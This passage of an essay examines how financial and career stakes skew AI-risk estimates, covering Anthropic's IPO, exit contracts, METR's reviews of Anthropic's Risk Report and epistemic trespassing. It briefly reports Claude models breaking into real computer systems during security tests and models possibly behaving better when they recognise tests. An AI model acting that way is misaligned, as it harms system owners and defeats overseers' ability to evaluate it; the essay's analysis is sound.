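Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier for a slightly smaller sale, shows that existing shareholders planned to sell only about 24 million shares, under 3% of those on offer. After the sale, nearly everything that founders, staff and early investors owned in the company therefore still depended on the share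 price. A hypothetical employee with 50,000 shares would have had $4.2 million at the offer price and would lose $830,000 if a safety scare cut that price by a fifth. Staff at OpenAI have had similar sums at stake. Reuters reported that current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025.

Owning shares in their company can affect what employees say and believe about AI risk, even though one employee's opinion will not move the share price. Staff may soften what they say in public because colleagues and managers will hear it. They may also come to believe that the risk is low, because it is unpleasant to think that a well-paid job endangers other people. Anonymous surveys remove the first effect but not the second.

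Both effects lower the stated risk, but probably more at some companies than at others. Dario Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier raises standards for the whole industry. An employee who accepts that argument can believe the risk is high and still feel good about the job. Holding the same belief would be much more awkward at a company whose leaders dismiss the risk.

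Safety staff at AI companies, such as Evan Hubinger, have incentives in both directions. Any shares they hold give them a reason to estimate the risk as low, while their position gives them a reason to estimate it as high. A reader can't tell from the job which incentive is stronger.

### Contracts that keep people quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, had refused to sign. The New York Times reported that he was prepared to give up shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

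After the report, OpenAI said it would drop the promise from its standard exit papers, let people keep the shares they had earned, and release former staff from the promise unless it had been mutual. Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce those terms against people who raised safety concerns.

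Former staff at both companies must still keep trade secrets. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 law has protected employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. It mainly covers employees whose job is to manage such risks, and it does not cover interviews with journalists.

Such contracts distort the public record much as unpublished drug trials do, so a former OpenAI employee's silence before mid-2024 is not a sign that they were content.

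### Executives

Executives usually own more shares than their staff, and they also have to raise money, recruit and lobby. Claiming that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity can help with all three. The claim appeals to investors, attracts people who want to do important work, and strengthens the case for rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. A compulsory $5 million audit would be a trivial expense for Anthropic but would bankrupt many start-ups. In 2023 Yann LeCun, who then worked at Meta, accused the heads of rival laboratories of using fear to win control of the industry through regulation. Meta was giving its models away at the time and stood to lose from such rules, so LeCun also had an interest in making the accusation.

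*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Amodei and the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that shows how hard it is to infer an executive's motives from the company's conduct. Amodei listed steps that he said had cost Anthropic a great deal, including its support for SB 53, strict safeguards against biological weapons, the delayed release of the Mythos model and support for export controls. Calvin's list included $500 billion in deals for computing power, an abandoned promise to slow or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not show its models were safe enough, and a draft bill that would override significant parts of state AI law.

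Both lists can be accurate. Some of the steps also serve more than one interest. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so supporting them may cost the company little, whereas refusing to sell to Chinese companies, which Amodei also mentioned, gives up revenue. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Executives have strong interests in both overstating and understating the risk, so a reader cannot assume that a probability one of them states, such as Amodei's 10–25%, is too low.

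### Academics, safety researchers and critics

Many academics who work on AI receive money from technology companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that, of the AI professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology firms. A professor's students may also hope to work at these companies. Academics may also resent the companies for having computing power that universities cannot afford. That resentment could lead them to call the companies reckless, which raises the stated risk, or their products overhyped, which lowers it.

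Safety researchers outside the companies, campaigners and authors gain grants, audiences and influence when people believe the risk is high. An author who had published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did in 2025, would find it embarrassing to conclude that the risk is 2%. But researchers, unlike campaigners for a halt, have little to gain from saying that doom is nearly certain, because their work is worth funding only if the danger is large and research can reduce it.

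The funding of safety research makes it harder to tell which way career stakes push researchers' opinions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that the main funder of non-profit work on AI, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. A researcher funded by Coefficient Giving depends on donors who take the danger seriously and also profit if Anthropic does well.

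Critics who describe AI as ordinary or overhyped rarely have much money at stake, but their reputations depend on that description. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for instance, are known for the book *AI Snake Oil* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. If they concluded that extinction was likely, they would have to take back the claims that made them well known.

People on each side notice the other side's stakes more readily than their own. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) fault the survey by Grace and colleagues partly because an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. That is fair to mention, but O'Donovan and colleagues work in a department that studies technology's social effects, and they would gain influence if policymakers shifted attention from extinction to those effects.

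The table shows which way career stakes seem most likely to push each group's opinions. The last column is a judgement based on the incentives, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Group | Reasons to state a lower risk | Reasons to state a higher risk | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Shares, salary, discomfort at doing harm | Pride in building something powerful | Lower |
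| Safety staff in companies | Shares, salary, loyalty to the employer | Importance of their own work | Unclear |
| Executives | Customers, regulators, lawsuits | Investors, recruits, rules that burden rivals | Unclear |
| AI academics | Industry grants, students' job prospects, dislike of hype | Resentment of the companies | Slightly lower |
| Independent safety researchers | Need for the problem to look solvable | Grants, standing | Higher |
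| Campaigners and authors who warn of extinction | Few | Donations, sales, standing | Higher |
| Critics who call AI ordinary or overhyped | Reputation, past publications | Few | Lower |

### Beliefs that change and people who choose

Suppose a survey found that staff at AI companies rated the risk lower than other researchers did. Their career stakes might have changed their beliefs. But people who were never worried may also be more willing to take such jobs, and staff may know something reassuring that others do not. To tell these causes apart, one would need to track the same people's opinions as they join and leave the companies.

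| Cause of the gap | Estimate before joining | Change after joining | Change after leaving and selling the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stake changes beliefs | Same as other researchers' | Falls | Rises again |
| People choose jobs that fit their beliefs | Already lower | None | None |
| Staff learn something reassuring | Same as other researchers' | Falls | None |

Suppose, using invented figures, that researchers who later join a company put the risk at 12% beforehand, while similar researchers who never join put it at 20%. Two years after joining, the first group says 8% and the second still says 20%. The gap is now 12 points, but 8 of those existed before anyone had a stake, so they come from job choice. If the joiners go back to 12% after leaving the company, the stake probably caused the other 4 points. If they stay at 8%, knowledge is the better explanation, although they may also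 have kept old friends and habits of thought. The comparison with researchers who never joined is needed because new developments in AI can change everyone's mind at once.

Another test is to give an outside reviewer who holds no shares the information that staff have. If that information is why staff are calm, the reviewer should become calmer too.

Surveys have generally asked each person only once, so the evidence on how opinions shift when people change jobs comes from individual cases. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, who told CBS News in March 2023, while still at Google, that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. About a month later he announced that he had left, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google. He now puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%.

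Hinton was already worried before he left Google, and he attributed his change of mind to how good the latest language models had become, so his case doesn't prove that Google's money had kept his estimate down. His job may have limited what he said more than what he believed. He was also 75 and had sold a company to Google a decade earlier, so he had less to lose by leaving than most employees would.

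People like Hinton, Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon decided when to leave, which is a problem for the test comparing people who leave with people who stay. If worry makes people resign, those who leave will be more worried even when the job changes nobody's beliefs. Their resignations also lower the average risk estimate among the remaining staff. If nine employees put the risk at 5% and one at 50%, the average is 9.5%, and it falls to 5% when the worried one resigns.

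Safety organisations also attract people who already share their view. Most people who work on preventing extinction were worried about it before they took the job, so their salaries need not be the cause of their high estimates. As with doctors who already admire a drug, this self-selection doesn't show whether the original belief was right.

### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles and how sure various people were that the missiles would hit their targets. Engineers and scientists who produced the evidence knew its gaps and were fairly uncertain. Managers and officials who were committed to the missile programmes, but only used the evidence, were the most certain. People hostile to the programmes, or committed to a rival weapon such as the bomber, were very uncertain. A graph of uncertainty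 against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle. MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough and returned to it in *The Certainty Trough* (1998).

In AI, the people closest to the work are those who train models and test their behaviour. Sales staff, investors, many executives and commentators who admire the technology are a step further away. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the trough as a reason to be sceptical when anyone with a political or financial stake in a technology assesses it. But MacKenzie's engineers also had careers at stake and were still uncertain, so his pattern only gives a reason to distrust the confidence of people who are committed to a technology without doing the work themselves.

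The pattern can also apply to people who expect disaster. Campaigners who rely on other people's safety research and are committed to its gloomiest conclusions may be more certain of them than the researchers who did the work.

Uncertainty about whether safety methods work should affect the probability a person states. An engineer who thinks their company's methods are equally likely to work, leaving a risk of 1%, or fail, leaving a risk of 30%, should say 15.5%. A sales manager at the same company who simply trusts the methods will say 1%. The two may own the same number of shares, so correcting for their stakes alone would leave most of the difference between their estimates.

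The "certainty trough", in which the users of a technology doubt it less than its builders do, does not appear everywhere. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who spent years among climate modellers, reported in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) that modellers were sometimes worse than the users of their models at seeing the models' faults, because they had put so much work into them. AI researchers may become attached to their methods in the same way. The doubts of someone close to the work are therefore more informative than their confidence, which could come from knowledge or attachment.

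### A company and its reviewer on the same question

In 2026 Anthropic and an outside reviewer judged the same risk from much of the same evidence, which is rare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in the company's previous rating. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and widespread misalignment, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from any that remained. It also listed ways the argument could fail. For example, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed and behave better in them than elsewhere.

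In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less faith in the alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

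The reasons matter because they lead to different predictions about later models. In the invented figures below, two people give the same estimate of today's risk, but their estimates differ by a factor of ten once models are capable of causing a catastrophe.

| | Trusts alignment and safeguards | Trusts limited capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model could cause a catastrophe | 30% | 3% |
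| Chance that it is dangerously misaligned | 5% | 30% |
| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 30% | 50% |
| Risk today (the product of the three) | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| Risk once the model certainly could | 1.5% | 15% |

METR's review is also a small test of whether private knowledge explains insider optimism. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report made Jurkovic and colleagues think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so on that point inside information made them more worried. However, they describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they saw no evidence beyond the internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages, although it did neither.

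METR had far more access for a second review, on the risk that AI would automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold by then. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is sensible but also serves its commercial interests.

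METR has stakes of its own. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, and that it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving. These ties would make METR gentler with Anthropic. But METR also looks for dangerous abilities in AI and becomes more important when it finds them, which would push it the other way.

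Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low. Their agreement is decent evidence, though weaker than agreement between two parties with nothing in common. METR's criticisms of the argument deserve more weight than its agreement, because friendships with Anthropic staff and access to the company gave METR reasons to keep quiet.

### Statements against interest

American courts accept some second-hand reports of a statement if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. A reader can apply the same idea to a claim about AI risk by asking how much more likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. The reader can then multiply their prior odds that the claim is true by that ratio to get the new odds.

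Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a company's monitoring has a serious gap. If the company would admit to a real gap 30% of the time but would claim a non-existent one only 1% of the time, an admission is 30 times as likely if there is a gap as if there is none. After an admission, the odds are 30 to 4, or a probability of 88%. Now suppose the company's lawyers would put a general warning about monitoring into a share prospectus 99% of the time if there were a gap and 90% of the time if there were none. The warning is only 1.1 times as likely if there is a gap, so it raises the probability from 20% to only 22%.

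Anthropic's prospectus has 94 pages of risks (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). These have little value as a confession, because companies that leave a risk out can face lawsuits from shareholders when it materialises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". A warning that AI research is about to accelerate dramatically has even less value as a confession, because many investors would welcome it.

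Specific admissions that a company could have avoided are better evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses several from August. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that it had let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. Such admissions can earn a company a reputation for honesty, but they also give critics and regulators specific facts to use against it.

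Anthropic gave two accounts of the incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In a letter to Congress, it described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, a description it later walked back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second account is more credible because it is worse for a company that sells those models. But the admission counts for somewhat less than it first appears to, because Britain's AI Security Institute had already reported a separate incident with a Claude model and Anthropic was planning an outside review, so a misleading account might soon have been exposed.

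The same test applies to people whose careers depend on the risk being high. A campaigner who says that a feared ability has failed to appear deserves extra weight, and so does a safety researcher who lowers a published estimate. So does a critic known for calling AI overhyped who admits that a model can do something the critic had said it could not.

A sacrifice is also evidence only of what the person believed at the time. When Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI shares, he showed that he sincerely distrusted the company in 2024. He has since founded an organisation that forecasts the arrival of very powerful AI, so his current warnings help his career. A reader should judge them like those of anyone else in that position.

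## When an outsider's opinion is epistemic trespassing

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and the other for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran trials and found no such benefits, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Manufacturers of vitamin C tablets paid for his vitamin C campaign, so he also had a conflict of interest. But the larger problem was that a brilliant chemist was judging a medical question, and correcting for the money would not have fixed that.

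Ballantyne, the philosopher who coined the term "epistemic trespassing", uses Pauling as his leading example. In his paper, a trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgement in another without the evidence or skills it requires. He leaves aside people with no expertise in anything, but *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (2018), a short piece he wrote with the psychologist David Dunning, uses the word for untrained people as well. Both kinds of outsider lack the same knowledge, but the expert's reputation makes listeners more likely to believe the claim.

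### What a trespasser lacks

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university subject. An expert in a field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Fame and job titles are not part of the definition. Experts can be wrong. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, though many of his views were mistaken.

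People can fall short in evidence, skills or both. A statistician who has not read a drug's trials has useful skills but lacks the evidence. A patient may have read every trial but be unable to recognise a badly designed one.

Trespassing is harder to spot on hybrid questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields, than when a chemist recommends a cancer treatment. Ballantyne's example is what killed the dinosaurs, a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. Another is whether people have free will. Philosophers once treated it as a matter of analysing concepts, but neuroscientists and psychologists have since run relevant experiments. Ballantyne thinks hybrid questions are now so common that ordinary researchers trespass often, usually without noticing.

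His argument for modesty has four steps:

1. I hold a confident view on a question that I know is hybrid.
2. I know that another field has relevant evidence or skills that I lack.
3. Forming a view without them is not a reliable or responsible way to answer the question.
4. I therefore have a reason to be less confident, unless I have good grounds for thinking that the gap does no harm.

The third step is the most open to dispute, because people often reach reliable answers without all the evidence. A mechanic who has run one dependable test on an engine can skip a second test that takes hours. Ballantyne replies that the mechanic knows the first test is good enough, whereas someone who knows that a question is hybrid has reason to doubt that one field's resources are enough to answer it. This reply is convincing if a hybrid question is one that cannot be answered well from one field. But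 Ballantyne also calls a question hybrid if experts in different fields could each try to answer it with their own resources, and some of those questions may need only one field's evidence.

He does not say how much less confident a trespasser should be. An invented example shows what a sensible reduction might look like. Suppose a chemist's knowledge of a molecule makes the odds 4 to 1 that it works as a medicine. Trials are ten times as likely to succeed if a drug works as if it does not, and ten times as likely to fail if it does not work as if it does. Before hearing about the trials, the chemist should be 80% confident that the drug works. Someone who knows both the chemistry and the trial results should be 98% confident if the trials succeeded (odds of 40 to 1) and 29% confident if they failed (odds of 4 to 10).

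The chemist's 80% is a good estimate for someone who has not seen the trials, and the chemist doesn't need to lower it to 50% out of modesty. It is still useful to others as a summary of the chemistry. The mistake is to treat it as the answer to the whole question, or to stick to it after the trials have failed.

### Three defences

Ballantyne considers three reasons trespassers might give for staying confident. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. He accepts this as a reason to ignore astrologers, who have techniques that others lack but no reliable method. When reviewers complained that the philosopher Colin McGinn's book on disgust had bypassed the scientific research, he gave a similar defence, that his question was purely philosophical.

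Judging a field worthless takes knowledge of the field, and anyone who learns enough about it to judge is no longer trespassing. People also tend to dismiss research they don't do themselves. Ballantyne has lost count of the philosophers outside his speciality who have called one of its central problems a waste of time. In a survey that Ballantyne and Dunning describe, distrust of scientists on subjects such as vaccines and climate change was concentrated among people who knew little about scientific method. Those people tended to believe that scientists can say whatever they like. Ballantyne and Dunning give no figures, and such a correlation cannot show that ignorance caused the distrust.

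Trespassers can also argue that evidence from their own field settles the matter. Ballantyne asks why, in that case, other people are still debating it. The evidence may be new, or the people who reject it may have a stake in doing so, but the trespasser has to give such an explanation and support it.

Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that skills transfer from one field to another. The biologist Richard Dawkins, for instance, has suggested that he cannot see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack. Even if his skills do transfer, he still needs the evidence from philosophy of religion. Skills also transfer less readily than people suppose. Reviewing research on expertise in *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler report that superior performance in one domain carries over very little to others.

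The experiments Ballantyne describes suggest that people transfer a skill more readily to tasks that resemble the ones they learned it on. In a 1941 study that repeated one from 1908, boys fired a BB gun at an underwater target. Some had first learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did. The lesson carried over because the new task was almost the same as the old one. In another study, children in Brazil who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street failed at similar sums on paper in a classroom. People can also apply a skill where it does not belong. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number.

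Most of these studies involve children or puzzles. A study by the psychologist Samuel Wineburg is closer to a professional moving to a new subject. He gave historians and high school students conflicting documents about the first battle of the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, other historians came next and the students came last. So a historian of another country was worth listening to about the battle, though less so than a specialist.

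Ballantyne gives two reasons why trespassers should doubt that their own skills have transferred. First, they have no record of success in the new field. They need one for the same reason that a classical pianist who claims to play jazz should demonstrate it by playing some. Second, they lack the background knowledge that general skills depend on. For example, a newcomer may know to consider alternative explanations but not know what they are.

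Ballantyne suspects that most important questions cannot be answered without trespassing, so he does not conclude that people should keep to their own subjects. Trespassers can learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did with the neuroscience of free will. They can limit their confident claims to a narrower question, or make a conditional claim, for example about what would follow if neuroscientists established a particular result. They can also ask an expert from the other field to test their answer. Trespassers who do none of these things should be less confident.

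### Neighbouring fields

The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson argued in a 2022 reply that crossing into another field is justified more often than Ballantyne allows, because fields overlap and some lie entirely inside others. Watson imagines a cancer specialist who recommends a bone marrow transplant for a patient. The blood specialist in charge of the patient's care overrules the recommendation because she knows the patient cannot absorb enough nutrition to survive a transplant. She uses none of the three defences, since she knows enough about cancer treatment and knows more about this patient than the cancer specialist does.

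Watson calls such crossings "epistemic neighborliness". The extent of a neighbour's authority depends on the overlap between the two fields. A hospital's lawyer can speak with authority about the criteria for declaring a patient brain-dead, because lawyers help write that policy, but not about how to set a ventilator.

Watson and Ballantyne disagree less than they seem to. Ballantyne defines a field by its questions, and the blood specialist has the evidence and skills for the particular question she answers, so by his definition she has not trespassed. Watson adds practical advice to compare the speaker's knowledge with the specific claim, since a job title is only a rough guide to what someone knows.

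He also cites successes by people from distant fields. The company InnoCentive posted online 21 problems that chemists at the drug company Eli Lilly had failed to solve, and outsiders solved just over a third of them. This is a good reason to let outsiders try, but it gives little reason to believe any one of them. If 200 people each had a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem, at least one would succeed 33% of the time, and almost every individual answer would still be wrong. Eli Lilly could test the answers and keep the one that worked, but someone who hears a single outsider on an untestable question can't do that.

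Watson's evidence from hospitals has a similar limit. He cites studies in which teams of different specialists cut medical errors by around 20%. In a team, someone who knows the subject can reject a colleague's bad suggestion. The studies therefore support Ballantyne's advice to collaborate, but they give little support to an outsider who comments alone.

Neil Levy and R. Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But a justified trespasser also needs a sense of how and to whom to defer. By deference they mean taking other people's opinions and the shape of existing debates very seriously, and being suitably cautious about dissent. This sense, which they call the guardrails, is mostly practical know-how that comes from long experience in a field, and trespassers almost always lack it.

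Their account fits Pauling well. As a great chemist, he had some of the skills needed to think about what a vitamin does in the body, but he seems to have lacked a sense of how heavily failed trials should count against a promising theory. The account's weakness is that experience in a field also teaches people to respect its mistakes. If a field defers to the wrong people, someone who has learned whom it defers to will defer to them too.

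### Who decides where a field ends

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, published on Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that experts are usually whoever a community of self-described experts accepts as such. His main complaint is that such a community can claim a field without having earned authority over it, which he calls squatting. One of his examples is string theory, a proposed theory of fundamental physics that was widely acclaimed while its supporters repeatedly and wrongly promised that it would become testable. Another is the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics, whose members won Nobel Prizes for models that, in Smith's view, bore little resemblance to reality.

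Smith also disputes Ballantyne's example of Dawkins. Dawkins had written about religion for at least a decade and no longer worked as a biologist, so it is unclear why philosophers of religion should decide whether he counts as a scholar of religion. Clergy and sociologists could also claim the subject. Several of Smith's readers told him that many scholars of religious studies regard the philosophers as the trespassers.

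Ballantyne's definition partly answers this. He defines expertise by evidence and skills, so a group with only credentials and mutual praise does not qualify. But listeners can see credentials much more easily than skills, so the definition does not help them recognise squatters. Newton's case raises another problem, because a community can have real expertise in Ballantyne's sense and still be wrong if the evidence of its time is poor. Listeners therefore need to know both who a field's experts are and whether its past answers turned out to be right.

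Smith's examples do not show that outsiders in general can spot what is wrong with such fields. He says the critics who exposed string theory and the freshwater school came mostly from adjacent areas, which makes them neighbours in Watson's sense. Examples are the physicist Lee Smolin and the economist Paul Krugman. The journalist Zeynep Tufekci was further from her own field when she argued, correctly, that health authorities were wrong about masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But Smith also mentions the many cranks who played down the virus or campaigned against vaccines. We can't tell how often outsiders are right from a list of those who were, unless someone also counts the ones who were wrong.

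His point about novelty has better support. In a study he cites, researchers asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear that people would be willing to wear. Each group was better at finding new solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own. Outsiders may therefore be a good source of arguments that specialists have overlooked, even when their verdicts deserve little weight.

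### Believing and speaking

Ballantyne's four steps are about what a person should believe. He does not object to people investigating questions outside their field, as long as they do not become confident without good reason. Speaking raises separate issues, because whether someone shares an opinion, and how forcefully, may not reflect how confident they are in it.

DiPaolo (2022) thinks an account of epistemic trespassing should explain why it is wrong even when trespassers do not realise they are doing it. Ballantyne's principle applies only to people who recognise that they lack another field's evidence or skills, and Pauling apparently did not recognise this. DiPaolo also thinks the explanation should depend on the trespasser being an expert, since lacking evidence is a fault anyone can have. He argues that trespassers abuse their authority as experts and neglect the vulnerability of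 novices, who cannot check what they hear.

This explains why an engineer who lectures relatives about politics does little harm. The relatives don't treat skill at building bridges as a reason to believe the claims. It is less informative about how often trespassers are wrong, which listeners need to know. But it does suggest the precaution of asking how persuasive the same argument would be coming from a stranger with no reputation.

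Mikkel Gerken proposed in 2018 that experts speaking outside their field should make clear that they are not giving expert testimony if listeners are likely to think they are, or could reasonably think so. With this disclaimer, the audience knows not to give the speaker's reputation any weight, though the opinion itself is no more accurate.

*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) argues that this is too lenient for a court of law. Satta says expert witnesses should not make claims outside their area of expertise if normally only a qualified expert could offer them. American courts let ordinary witnesses report what they saw or heard, and let expert witnesses give opinions because of their expertise. A witness who admitted that an opinion was not an expert one would remove the court's only reason to hear it.

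Satta illustrates the danger with the trial of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat in a guard's face during an attempted escape in 1988. The state prosecuted him for attempted murder, which in Texas requires an act that could have caused death. Saliva does not transmit HIV. The court admitted four people as experts on the virus.

| Witness | Side | Background | Testimony about saliva |
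|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Pollard | Defence | Professor of internal medicine and microbiology who directed HIV research | Nobody had ever shown that it transmits HIV |
| Mark Dowell | Prosecution | Infectious disease physician | The chance was "low but certainly not zero" |
| Lorraine Day | Prosecution | Orthopaedic surgeon who had researched AIDS on her own | There were documented cases |
| Paul Cameron | Prosecution | Psychologist with no medical training | Most experts agreed on about ten cases |

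The jury convicted Weeks, and three higher courts let the conviction stand. Three witnesses supported the prosecution's case and one opposed it, but the only two who said that saliva had actually transmitted the virus had the least relevant training.

Satta believes that judges and jurors can often recognise moderate and severe trespassing from a witness's credentials and track record. He adds that trespassing can be evidence against the claim itself, because it suggests that no qualified expert was willing to make it. That inference is reasonable when a lawyer could have hired anyone, but weaker for television and newspapers, which may choose an outsider for being famous.

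### Experiments on overconfidence

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that people who know little about a subject tend not to realise how little they know. Ballantyne uses it to predict that many trespassers will remain confident. Dunning gave Scientific American the example of a law professor who knew some evolutionary biology and mathematics. The professor built a model that predicted 500, or perhaps 5,000, COVID-19 cases in the United States, which went on to record more than 100 million.

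*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring what happens when people leave their own subject. In it, 43 IT professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, answered 20 questions about the IT industry and 20 about the university. For each question, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. Everyone therefore answered questions on a subject they knew and on one they did not.

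When people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the truth, the ranges usually contain it only about half the time. McKenzie and colleagues found that participants were about equally overconfident on their own subject and on one outside it. Outside their subject, their ranges were centred further from the truth but were also wider, so they contained it about as often.

In a second experiment, people wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices. Listeners may therefore take an expert's stated range too literally, even on the expert's own subject. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the truth half the time must be made about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time.

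Everyone in the study of IT professionals and students had a subject of their own, so the study cannot show whether expertise in one subject makes people more overconfident about another. It also gave the IT professionals no reason to think that their skills applied to questions about a university, whereas Pauling had plenty of reason to think that chemistry applied to medicine.

Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and Dunning tested a different kind of overconfidence, claiming to know things that do not exist. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, they asked 100 people how well they knew 15 financial terms, three of them invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the invented terms. In another experiment, the researchers randomly gave participants an easy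 geography quiz, a hard one or none. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable and were more likely to say they knew of places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Because the quizzes were assigned randomly, feeling like an expert probably caused the false claims.

*When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* also reports in its abstract that people who felt knowledgeable in one domain, such as biology, made more false claims specifically in that domain. This complicates its use as evidence about trespassing. If this result is right, success in chemistry does not by itself make someone overconfident about medicine. The person must also come to feel like an expert in medicine, as Pauling seems to have done.

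Real knowledge has the opposite effect to the feeling of knowledge. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning combined 17 of their studies in 2024 and found that true expertise gives modest protection against such false claims, according to a summary from the journal OBHDP (2024). *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared experts with non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall, but when they chose a wrong answer, they were at least as confident in it as non-experts were in theirs. *Are experts overconfident?* (2023), a review of research from several disciplines, found that the answer depends on the measure. For example, experts tend to underrate themselves relative to others, but appear overconfident in studies that use economic models.

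No study measures how much more often trespassers are wrong or how overconfident they are, so there is no effect size comparable to the medical ones. To measure this, researchers would need to ask questions that fall between two fields and have known answers, then compare specialists in the right field, specialists in the wrong one and people with no speciality. Even then, the result would probably justify giving outsiders' estimates less weight rather than shifting them, because trespassers can err towards either answer.

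### Five questions to ask about an outsider's opinion

How much less weight depends on what the outsider knows about the particular question. Five questions help to settle that:

1. **What evidence does the question need?** List the fields that have some of it before looking at who is speaking. Otherwise it is tempting to decide that the question belongs to whichever field one's favourite speaker comes from. For Pauling's claim the list would include the chemistry of vitamin C, but clinical trials matter most.
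2. **Does the speaker have that evidence?** Look for discussion of specific studies, or collaboration with someone who knows them. Day had read about AIDS, whereas Pollard directed research on it. A speaker who lacks part of the evidence may still be a good source on the rest.
3. **Does the speaker's skill transfer?** The best sign is a record of success on similar questions in the new field. Without one, consider how similar the two kinds of work are. Wineburg's other historians were reading the same kinds of document as the specialists, which is a much shorter step than the one from chemistry to cancer treatment.
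4. **Does the speaker engage with the field's best replies?** Specialists who disagree with the speaker should be able to recognise their own argument in the speaker's account of it. The speaker need not agree with them. Someone who can explain dissent only by fraud or stupidity has probably not understood it.
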